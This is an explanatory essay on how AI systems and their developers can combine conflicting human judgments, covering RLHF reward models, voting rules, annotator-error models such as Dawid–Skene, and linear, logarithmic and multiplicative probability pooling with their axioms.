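# Combining conflicting human feedback in AI systems: human heuristics or recommended statistical rules

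## What it means to combine conflicting judgments

An AI system that learns from many people, or takes advice from them, will receive conflicting judgments. One reviewer may mark a reply as helpful while another marks it as harmful, and the system still has to respond. Its response reflects some method of combining the two reviews, even if nobody chose that method.

Several fields study how to combine conflicting judgments. Statisticians and philosophers of probability work on merging forecasts. Social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France, deals with votes, rankings and sets of linked yes-or-no judgments. Psychologists and experimental economists study what people do when asked to form one answer from conflicting opinions. People's methods can differ from those theorists recommend,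 and a developer choosing a method for an AI system could draw on either.

Current models already pick a method when nobody gives them one. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, showed three language models two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9 out of 10, and both rated option D at 4. C wins under the utilitarian sum, which picks the option with the highest total benefit, while D wins under a rule based only on the less satisfied user's rating. Du collected 1,200 cases with this kind of conflict, half from randomly generated ratings and half from real film ratings. When the request left the method open, the models still named a single option in 93 to 98% of their responses.

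The models differed in which rule they favored. On the generated ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total in about 96% of the cases where it committed to an option, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 44%. All the models applied either rule without error when the prompt named it, so the difference was not due to trouble with arithmetic. These shares are not settled policies, since running an identical prompt a second time changed the choice in 8 to 20% of cases, depending on the model. When users said that they wanted to settle the trade-off themselves, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked. Ordinary requests don't include such a statement, and the model then settles the trade-off itself.

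### The basic terms

Broadly, a judgment is any answer a person gives to a question. The simplest kind is a yes or no to a proposition, such as "this reply contains a factual error". A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, and a person's probabilities must be consistent, so someone who puts 0.7 on "unsafe" must put 0.3 on "safe". A preference compares options. Social choice theory usually assumes that each person has a preference ordering that covers every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such an ordering doesn't show how strongly the person feels. Ratings are meant to capture that strength, but one person's 4 may not mean the same as another's.

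A profile is the full list of individual judgments on a question. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective judgment. This definition is broad enough to include both majority voting and always adopting the first person's judgment. Even when only three people vote yes or no, and the result can be a tie, there are 6,561 possible rules, because each of the eight possible profiles can lead to any of three outcomes. Choosing sensibly among them requires some principle that rules most of them out.

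According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule in this sense is a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions, so two people who follow different steps but always reach the same answers are using the same rule. In Du's example, someone might choose option D by finding the highest minimum rating, or by ruling out everything that either user seemed to hate and taking what remained. A choice that fits a rule therefore does not show that anyone computed the rule. Du makes this reservation about the language models, and it applies equally to experiments on people.

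A human heuristic is a method people use, without instruction, to combine others' judgments. A recommended rule is one that somebody defends with axioms (explicit conditions that a good rule should meet), a statistical model or measured accuracy, whether or not anyone uses it in daily life.

### Human feedback in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic version in three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on questions with good answers until it responds like an assistant. Next, people see prompts with two replies each and mark the better reply, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. Finally, the assistant writes many replies to new prompts, the reward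 model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages. AI models now supply some of the feedback that people used to give, but people are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers who help improve its models.

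The reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number predicting how well people will like the reply. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If two replies have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Suppose 100 people compare the same two replies and 60 prefer A. For that pair by itself, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of preferring A. The lead is the same whether all 100 people were nearly undecided or 60 were certain that A was better and 40 were certain that it was worse.

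So fitting a reward model combines judgments, though it looks like ordinary estimation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method treats the people who give feedback as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When those people really disagree, fitting the model becomes a form of preference aggregation. Under idealised conditions, it ranks replies as the Borda rule does, a voting method that gives points for each rank. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly criticises RLHF for resolving disagreement between paid annotators only implicitly. Lambert lists whether to treat such disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

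Some information is lost even earlier. Lambert recounts that early work at Anthropic had people rate on an eight-point scale how much better one reply was than another, but reduced each rating to which reply they preferred before training. Requiring a single winner can discard more. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 participants in Malaysia judge which replies were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, more than one reply had majority support. The sample is too small to show how common this is elsewhere, and asking which replies are acceptable leaves more room for several winners than asking which is best. Still, a method that keeps only the top reply would have discarded others that most of the judges found acceptable.

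### Two examples

Three assessors read a piece of advice that an AI system has drafted. They put the probability that it is unsafe at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The operator needs one number, because the system will withhold the advice if that number is high enough.

One sensible colleague says 0.7, since two of the three assessors gave that figure and the other may just be overcautious. Another wants a number between 0.7 and 0.9, so that every assessor influences the result. A third argues for a number above 0.9, higher than any assessor gave, because if each of them noticed a different fault in the advice, the group as a whole has more reason for alarm than any one member had. Somebody else might choose 0.9 to be safe, but this confuses how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The operator could account for severity separately by lowering the threshold for withholding the advice.

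The three numbers alone are not enough to settle this. Dietrich and List (2014) discuss a similar panel of three climate experts in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* and ask whether the individuals rely on the same information or on private information. The colleague who wants to go above 0.9 is assuming that the assessors' information is private. The answer also depends on how often such advice is unsafe. If eight drafts in ten are unsafe, an assessor who says 0.7 has found something mildly reassuring in this one. The choice can determine whether the advice is released. If advice is blocked above 0.75, the colleague who says 0.7 would release it and all the others would block it.

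In the second example, five evaluators rank three replies, A, B and C, to the same question.

| Number of evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Three of the five evaluators think A is the best reply, which is a reason to choose it. But the other two rank A last, while all five rank B first or second, which is a reason to choose B. C has no serious case, because all five prefer B to it. Reasonable people could choose either A or B, and they would probably want to know how strongly the evaluators feel, which the rankings omit. The three who prefer A may barely care while the two who rank it last find it offensive, or the reverse may be true.

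The system might also avoid settling on one answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that return several winners, which a chatbot could merge into one reply. It also describes rules that return probabilities, so that the chatbot sometimes gives A and sometimes B. These are also aggregation rules, and someone has to decide that they suit the case.

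### Describing, recommending and accepting

Arguments about which answer an AI should give in these examples tend to mix up three questions. The first is how people combine judgments. Researchers can answer this by experiment, showing people the five rankings, asking which reply the group should get, and counting the answers. The second is how people or machines should combine them. Answering that requires proofs, statistical models and checks of accuracy, as well as a view about what the collective answer is for. The third is what people will accept, which researchers can learn only by asking those who live with the result.

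Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If most people picked B in the experiment, that would be evidence of a human heuristic. Showing that an AI ought to pick B would take a further argument, such as that people's choices reveal a sound sense of fairness, or merely that imitating them is safe. A rule can also have an excellent proof behind it and still seem absurd to the people it governs. Conitzer and colleagues expect that a principled use of social choice would make AI systems fairer, make feedback on factual questions more accurate and bring broader public buy-in. This is a reasonable hope, but axioms cannot confirm the claim about buy-in, because it is a prediction about the public.

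Acceptance can mean approving of the decision a rule gives (outcome acceptance) or of the rule itself (procedure acceptance). The user who rated option C at 1 might agree that maximising total satisfaction is a fair policy and still resent getting C. Another user might be pleased with C but appalled at how the system chose it. Neither kind of acceptance requires anyone to change their mind about the original question. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which members take on as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they adopt only when acting for the group. For example, an assessor who said 0.9 can accept a system that acts on a lower number while still believing 0.9.

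People's stated judgments are not always stable or consistent, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for this before combining the judgments. They worry that the "true" values behind the correction may not correspond to anything real, and that someone could use the correction to remove inconvenient feedback. Whether to correct judgments is a separate question from whether an AI should copy the way people combine them, although "respect what people actually do" can sound like an answer to both.

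Finally, statisticians don't recommend a single rule. For a choice between two options, different aims can support the same rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out arguments for majority rule based on equal treatment, the chance of getting the facts right, and satisfying as many people as possible, each with its own assumptions. With three options, well-known voting methods can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters for which three such methods produce three different orders, each with a different option first. For probabilities, Dietrich and List compare linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling, and find that they serve different goals and rest on different assumptions about what the forecasters know.

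People don't follow a single rule either. Someone who splits the difference between two estimates of a repair bill may go with the majority on where to eat, and listen only to the most worried friend about whether a mushroom is edible. Even within one kind of task, Du notes from earlier research on group recommendations, how suitable a rule seems can depend on how preferences are spread within the group. To be testable, a claim like "people average, and experts say they shouldn't" therefore needs to specify a task, a behaviour observed in that task, and the rule it departs from.

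## Disagreement as error and disagreement as difference in values

Whether a question has a correct answer matters more than most features of a task when choosing an aggregation rule. If two doctors disagree about whether a bone is broken, one of them is wrong, and a good rule tends to find the right answer. Two diners who disagree about how much salt belongs in a shared soup may not be wrong about anything, so a good rule treats both fairly. Young, in *Optimal Group Decisions*, attributes the aim of finding the correct answer to the eighteenth-century founders of voting theory and contrasts it with seeking a fair compromise between differing values. Young shows that both aims lead to the same method under suitable conditions. Often they don't, and then a developer has to know whether the annotators disagree because some are mistaken or because their values differ.

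### Majorities and the truth

The classic argument for settling a factual question by majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, state it for voters choosing between two options, one of them correct. Each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that the share of correct votes settles near p, which is more than half.

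Suppose three reviewers independently check whether a reply contains a factual error, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five reviewers the majority would be right about 84% of the time, and with eleven about 92%. But if each of the three were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35% of the time, and adding reviewers would lower that figure further.

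The improvement from majority voting depends on reviewers judging independently. If even one of the three copies another, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one person, because the two matching votes always decide the result. People also tend to overlook copying when they count opinions.

Shared mistakes can lower the accuracy of a majority vote more than copying does. Suppose all three reviewers get 55% of replies right, and on each of the other 45%, two of the three make the same mistake. If the mistakes are spread evenly among the reviewers, each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 55% of the time. Annotators who follow the same flawed guidelines could easily make shared mistakes like these.

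Equal votes are also not the best rule when reviewers differ in skill. If reviewers judge independently and two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each reviewer a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the reviewer's probability of being right. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time then outweighs two who are right 70% of the time. To use this rule, the developer has to know how accurate each reviewer is.

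### Estimating error rates and answers together

Usually nobody has a list of correct answers to check the reviewers against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where the true response was unknown. Their method describes each annotator by a table of error rates, which gives, for each true category, how often that person assigns each label. One annotator might catch nearly every harmful reply and also flag many harmless ones, while another does the opposite. The method estimates these tables and the true labels together:

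1. Start with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority label.
2. Treat those answers as true, and work out each annotator's error rates and how common each category is.
3. Use the error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each category for every item.
4. Repeat the last two steps, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through the third step for one item that two annotators assign to category 1 and another assigns to category 2.

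| | If the true category is 1 | If the true category is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How common the category is | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the first annotator says 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the second annotator says 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the third annotator says 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Dividing each product by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 11%, although it won the vote. This is partly because category 1 is rare. But even if the two categories were equally common, category 1 would get only 34%, since the dissenting annotator is much more accurate than the other two.

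Annotators who label without reading don't influence the result, and those who are consistently too strict remain useful because the calculation allows for their strictness. If too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the method can't identify the true labels. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 annotators per item. Most items received a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. But that certainty depends on the assumption that each item has exactly one true category.

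This assumption matters when annotators have different standards. Suppose six of ten annotators find a certain type of joke harmless, the other four find it offensive, and they split the same way on hundreds of jokes. The method will typically treat the larger group's standard as the truth, assign the four a high error rate, and give little weight to their objections to the next joke.

### The most likely ranking

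Condorcet applied similar reasoning to rankings. He supposed that the options have a true order and that each voter judges every pair independently, getting each comparison right with the same probability p above 1/2. The majorities can then form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and Condorcet's instructions for breaking cycles were notoriously obscure. Procaccia and colleagues present Young's reading, which seems to have become the accepted one: choose the ranking under which the recorded votes are most probable. For any candidate ranking, that probability is proportional to

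p^(number of agreements) × (1 − p)^(number of disagreements),

where each voter's verdict on each pair counts once. Because p is above 1/2, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most verdicts. Choosing this ranking is the Kemeny rule. The same rule follows from the Mallows model, which avoids the odd implication that individual voters often contradict themselves.

In the earlier example, three evaluators ranked the replies A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, which makes 15 pairwise judgments. The order A, B, C matches 11 of them; B, A, C matches 10; and B, C, A matches 9. Kemeny's rule therefore ranks A first.

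The most likely ranking need not start with the reply that is most likely to be best. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), Young found that Kemeny gives the most likely ranking at any level of noise, but that when votes are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the best guess for the top option. This happens with the five evaluators. If all orders are equally likely beforehand and evaluators get 70% of comparisons right, A has a 62% chance of being best and B has a 37% chance. If they get only 55% right, B leads by 44% to 40%, because two fairly likely orders begin with B and only one begins with A. A and B are equally likely to be best at an accuracy of about 59%. So even a developer who is sure that one reply is objectively best needs some idea of how reliable the evaluators are.

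*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) found that only some common voting rules give the most likely answer under at least one model in which voters err independently.

### When a minority label is not a mistake

All these methods assume that each item has a correct label, which annotators sometimes miss. The opposing view is that some annotators apply different values or standards, so an uncommon label may be exactly what the annotator meant. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which concerns sexism labels in Arabic, cites earlier findings that beliefs and identity shape what people consider offensive, and that disagreement about what follows from a sentence persists as researchers collect more ratings. Persistence alone is weak evidence of a difference in values, because annotators who are each right 70% of the time would keep splitting about 70 to 30 however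 many of them there were.

An analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it sorts disagreements by cause. It found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which people judged AI replies. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The rest included ambiguous tasks as well as clashes of values.

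People also stand by many of their unusual answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their reasons in writing. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons under blinded conditions. When Chew and colleagues took the consensus as the truth, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an "error" that other pairs had. When they counted only labels later rejected by the annotator who gave them, the odds for ambiguous pairs were 0.68 times those for other pairs. The ninefold figure is somewhat inflated, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotation patterns themselves. Still, if the unusual labels on ambiguous pairs had been slips, the annotators should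 have rejected more of their own. The task was also about sentence meaning, where one might expect less room for personal standards than in judging offence.

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines moral judgments in 600 posts with sharply divided comments, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters say who was in the wrong. A language model recorded whether each comment attributed harm, intent, empathy or apology to the person who posted, and scored how well the comment was reasoned. Software then found the set of claims that conflicted least with the well-reasoned comments, and fixed rules turned those claims into a verdict. The verdict differed from the forum's in 62% of cases, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time.

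The 62% doesn't measure how often majorities are wrong, because the forum's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, which may not be the most common label. The system also relies on moral rules that Munir and colleagues chose, such as the rule that people who cause harm intentionally are always in the wrong, even if they apologise. They criticise majority voting for treating disagreement as noise, but their own system treats comments as testimony of varying credibility and returns one verdict. The study shows that weighing reasons instead of popularity changes many verdicts, but it doesn't establish whether the new verdicts are more correct or just stricter.

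Sometimes people agree on every fact and differ only in what they will tolerate. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) represents each person's standard as an interval, such as the range of political slant they would accept in an AI answer. Suppose three evaluators accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5 on a left–right scale. If they vote on each point separately, a majority allows 2.5 and 4.5 but forbids 3.5, which leaves a gap in the accepted range. One of Miller's rules instead takes the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits, which gives 2 to 5. The case for this rule rests on conditions such as treating everyone alike and always producing an unbroken range, and it does not require true limits that the evaluators are trying to detect.

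### Three kinds of judgment

Two labels can also differ because the people who gave them answered different questions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) complain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers use the word "preference" for several things. A welfare preference is about only what is good for oneself. An all-things-considered preference is about what is best overall, including social and moral considerations. A judgment of goodness of a kind is about how well something meets the standard for a particular role or criterion, such as being a helpful or truthful reply.

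Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Counting the answers equally makes sense for measuring immediate enjoyment, but it is a poor way to decide whether the model should do this, since it ignores the people who own the stories. They suggest that copyright holders might get a veto.

In their view, annotators in RLHF mostly judge goodness of a kind, because developers ask them how well a reply meets a criterion, not what they would like for themselves. They count toxicity and harmfulness labels among these judgments and warn that a majority can easily get them wrong. If most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their labels will let such tropes through. Developers could instead select annotators whom the harm would affect most directly or, where disagreement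 is severe, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend these remedies partly on moral grounds and partly because the people most affected tend to know more about the harm. The second reason treats disagreement as error, since it implies that the majority is mistaken. So calling a label a judgment of goodness of a kind does not settle whether a dissenting label is a mistake, though it does usefully tell the developer what the annotators were asked to judge. Deciding whom to weight is still a moral choice even if the rule is a plain majority, and Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make the same point about choosing any aggregation procedure in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

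### A mixed case: harmful medical advice

Suppose a user in severe pain asks an assistant about taking more than the dose on the packet for a few days. The assistant says how much more would be tolerable and which warning signs to watch for. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, must label the advice harmful or not harmful. Each estimates the risk of serious injury and has a limit on how much risk such advice may carry.

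| Reviewer | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 2% | Not harmful |
| Ben | 4% | 2% | Harmful |
| Carla | 4% | 5% | Not harmful |

The majority label is "not harmful". Now suppose good medical evidence puts the risk at 4%. Ana was wrong about a fact and, by her own standard, should change her label, which would make the majority label "harmful". Carla already had the right figure and has no reason to change hers. She and Ben disagree about how much risk is worth taking to relieve pain, so more evidence about the size of the risk won't end their disagreement.

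Distinguishing the three kinds of judgment helps clarify which question reviewers should answer. Carla might want this advice for herself, consider it poor by the standards of medical advice, and still think the assistant should give it because some users will exceed the dose anyway. Those judgments are consistent, and if the only question on the form is "is this harmful?", her answer could reflect any of them. Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish evaluating how good or bad an option is from classifying it as permissible or forbidden. One reviewer may use "harmful" to mean that the advice carries some risk, and another to mean that the assistant must not give it.

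But sorting the answers into kinds does not separate facts from values, because Carla's view on each question would probably change if the risk turned out to be 40%. It is better to ask reviewers separately how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. The developer can then combine the risk estimates using a rule chosen for accuracy, and the limits using a rule chosen for fairness. With a risk of 4% and a median limit of 2%, the advice counts as harmful. The separation won't be perfect, since somebody still has to decide what counts as a serious injury.

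### Whether labels alone are enough

An AI system given only the three labels could not infer any of this, because Ana's and Carla's labels are identical. More reviewers wouldn't solve the problem because, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a 60–40 split can have different causes, which here could be individual error or two camps with different standards.

Repeated labels on many items are more informative, because asking people again exposes random slips and a long record shows whether the same people keep agreeing with each other. Chew and colleagues test what acceptance of a label depends on. If disagreement comes from hard items with a single truth, acceptance should vary mainly between items. If people have their own standards, it should vary mainly between people, and some pairs should regularly accept or reject each other's labels. In the sentence data, the standard deviation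 of acceptance (on the log-odds scale) was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between pairings of labeller and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth. With only four annotators, and items varying almost as much as judges, a mixture of the two seems at least as good a description.

Even a clear pattern of agreement among annotators would have several possible explanations. Specialists may agree with one another while novices share a misconception, or two annotators may rely on the same bad shortcut. Chew and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as evidence of differing interpretations, not proof. The Dawid–Skene tables are also ambiguous, because the same response rates can describe a careless annotator or a careful one with a stricter standard.

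An AI system cannot reliably tell errors from differences in values using labels alone. It needs other information, such as the annotators' reasons or what happened to people who followed the advice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defines annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or a misreading of the instructions, and a bare label does not record its reason. A system could also tell the reviewers the true risk and see who changes their answer. Ana probably would and Carla would not, although some people hold on to factual mistakes too. Even the simpler checks are impossible with much of the existing data, because major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or keep only a single consensus label.

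## Rules for pooling probabilities and the axioms behind them

A developer who asks reviewers how large a risk is, separately from how much risk they would accept, gets several probabilities for one factual question. The three assessors who put the probability that a draft is unsafe at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 gave answers of this kind. Suppose they all mean the same thing by "unsafe", so they disagree only about a fact, and the operator wants the most accurate number their reports support. The standard rules give answers from 0.77 to 0.98, and the range can be much wider.

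### The three pools

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A) are the probabilities that n people give to an event A, and the weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative and sum to 1, the collective probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

With equal weights, the linear pool of the assessors' probabilities is their average, 2.3 / 3, or about 0.77. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call averaging the most popular way to combine expert forecasts.

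The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average instead. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. In the example there are only two, "unsafe" and "safe". For each world ω,

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where c is the number that makes the results sum to 1. For a yes-or-no question it is easier to work with odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The reports of 0.7 become odds of 7/3 and the report of 0.9 becomes odds of 9. Their product is 49, the cube root of 49 is about 3.66, and odds of 3.66 correspond to a probability of about 0.79.

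The multiplicative pool needs another input, the shared prior p. This is the probability that all the assessors would have given before looking at their own evidence, for example because they know what share of such drafts turn out to be unsafe. The rule multiplies the prior by each person's departure from it:

P(ω) = c × p(ω) × [P₁(ω) / p(ω)] × … × [Pₙ(ω) / p(ω)].

If the prior was 0.5, the prior odds are 1. Multiplying them by 7/3, 7/3 and 9 for the three reports gives odds of 49, or a probability of 0.98. If the prior was 0.7, the two assessors who report 0.7 found nothing to change it. Only the third assessor's evidence changes the probability, so the result is that assessor's 0.90.

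| Shared prior | Effect of a report of 0.7 on the odds | Effect of a report of 0.9 on the odds | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 21 | × 81 | over 0.999 |
| 0.5 | × 2.33 | × 9 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | × 1 | × 3.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | × 0.58 | × 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | × 0.26 | × 1 | 0.38 |

The 0.38 in the last row is correct, even though it is far below every report. With a prior this high, a report of 0.7 is evidence that the draft is safe, as it was when eight drafts in ten were unsafe, and two separate findings of this kind lower the probability more than one does. An operator who blocks advice above 0.75 would then release a draft that all three assessors consider probably unsafe.

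The same reports can support such different answers because a probability combines a person's prior belief with their evidence, and doesn't show whether anyone else found the same evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, separates the prior from the evidence by taking the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, each person's report equals the prior plus the strength of their evidence. The logarithmic pool averages those strengths, so it gives the belief of an imaginary assessor with evidence of average strength. The multiplicative pool adds them. Adding therefore suits the colleague who wanted to go above 0.9, while averaging makes sense if all three assessors noticed the same fault and differ only in how much it worries them.

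### Five axioms

Theorists often choose between the pools by first choosing axioms. Two of the usual axioms concern new information. Let L(ω) be the probability of a piece of information if ω is the real world. By Bayes' rule, someone with probabilities P who learns this information should update to probabilities Pᴸ, with Pᴸ(ω) proportional to P(ω) × L(ω). In the table, F is the pooling rule.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Pools that satisfy it |
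|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | If all members have the same probabilities, the group has them too | F(P, …, P) = P | Linear, logarithmic |
| Eventwise independence | The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event | F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) for some function D_A | Linear |
| Zero preservation | If all members give an event zero, so does the group | If P₁(A) = … = Pₙ(A) = 0, then F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A) = 0 | All three |
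| External Bayesianity | It doesn't matter whether all members learn something before pooling or the group learns it afterwards | F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | Logarithmic |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | It doesn't matter whether one member learns something before pooling or the group learns it afterwards | F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | Multiplicative |

Dietrich and List define the logarithmic and multiplicative pools only for people who give every world a positive probability, so those pools satisfy zero preservation trivially. On a single yes-or-no question, all three pools satisfy eventwise independence, because the probability of "unsafe" determines the probability of "safe". A rule that always copies one chosen person satisfies the first four axioms. It is a linear or logarithmic pool with all the weight on that person.

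No rule satisfies all five axioms, because the last two conflict. Suppose all n members update on information with the same L. Individualwise Bayesianity, applied to one member after another, requires the group to update on L n times, while external Bayesianity requires it to update once. A rule can't do both if there are two or more members and the information favours some worlds over others. External Bayesianity makes sense when everybody receives the same piece of information, and individualwise Bayesianity makes sense when each member receives a separate piece and the pieces happen to be equally strong.

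Individualwise Bayesianity also conflicts with unanimity preservation. If all n members hold the same probabilities P, unanimity preservation makes P the group's probabilities too. If each member then updates privately on L, they all hold Pᴸ. Unanimity preservation therefore requires the group to hold Pᴸ, but individualwise Bayesianity again requires the group to update n times.

Without individualwise Bayesianity, four axioms remain. The logarithmic pool satisfies all four on a single yes-or-no question, but with three or more possible worlds, only copying one person's probabilities does. This is because only linear pools then satisfy both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence, a theorem that Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway.

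A sketch of the proof starts with three mutually exclusive events, A, B and C, one of which must happen. If all members have the same probabilities and give B zero, the group must also give B zero, and by eventwise independence it must do so whatever the members think about A and C. "A or B" is then as probable as A, for each member and for the group, so the same function must turn the members' probabilities into the group's for both events. By the same argument, "A or B" shares its function with B, so a single function D applies to all events. Since the probabilities of exclusive events add up, D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y are the lists of the members' probabilities for A and for B. D must also stay between 0 and 1, so it can only be a weighted average. The argument fails with just two worlds, because there is no third event to let x and y vary freely.

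A linear pool that gives weight to more than one person violates external Bayesianity. Suppose an automated checker clears the draft, and clearance is ten times as likely for a safe draft as for an unsafe one. If the assessors learn this before pooling, their probabilities that the draft is unsafe fall to 0.19, 0.19 and 0.47, which average 0.28. If the operator averages the original reports and then updates, the result is 0.25. The logarithmic pool gives 0.27 in either order. When the assessors update first, each contributes the likelihood L raised to that assessor's weight. The weights sum to 1, so these factors multiply to L, the same factor the operator applies when updating after pooling.

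### How convincing the axioms are

Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a group split a large problem into small ones and pool the probabilities for each event separately. It also prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. The axiom is related to a condition in Arrow's theorem about rankings.

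But the axiom also makes the group ignore useful information. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, so reports probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98% for the three beds. Another has looked under the second bed and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Together they have almost established that the monster is under the third bed. The linear pool gives that bed 49.98%, because both experts did. The logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%. The multiplicative pool, starting from equal probabilities for the three beds, gives it 99.8%, which is correct if the experts' checks are independent given the monster's location.

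The logarithmic pool's strong response to low probabilities is risky when an assessor reports one carelessly. If the third assessor had said 0.0001 instead of 0.9, the linear pool would be 0.47 and the logarithmic pool only 0.08. A single report of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, unless another assessor reports 1, in which case the pool is undefined.

Eventwise independence is least plausible for compound events. Dietrich and List see no reason why the group's probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, and not on what they think about snow and about wind. They later propose, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalised. Part two* (2017), pooling the probabilities of basic events first and letting these constrain the rest. The axiom also prevents a group from giving members different weights on different events, even where that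 might seem sensible, such as trusting a doctor more on whether advice causes injury and a lawyer more on whether it breaks the law. If weights vary between events in the same set of possibilities, the results may not add up as probabilities must.

*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) starts with experts who run an experiment and have to decide whether to pool their opinions before or after they see the result. The argument for external Bayesianity is that if the order matters, someone who holds a relevant fact can influence the group by choosing when to reveal it. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* used this axiom to single out the logarithmic pool under certain regularity conditions. Dietrich and List think the extra conditions needed for uniqueness are technical and not compelling in themselves.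 Without them, other rules also satisfy the axiom, including some whose weights change with the profile of opinions.

The axiom may also leave no room for learning whom to trust. If one expert predicted new evidence that another thought very unlikely, it seems right to give the first expert more weight from then on. A pool with fixed weights won't do that, and a pool that does will usually give different answers depending on whether we pool before or after updating on the evidence.

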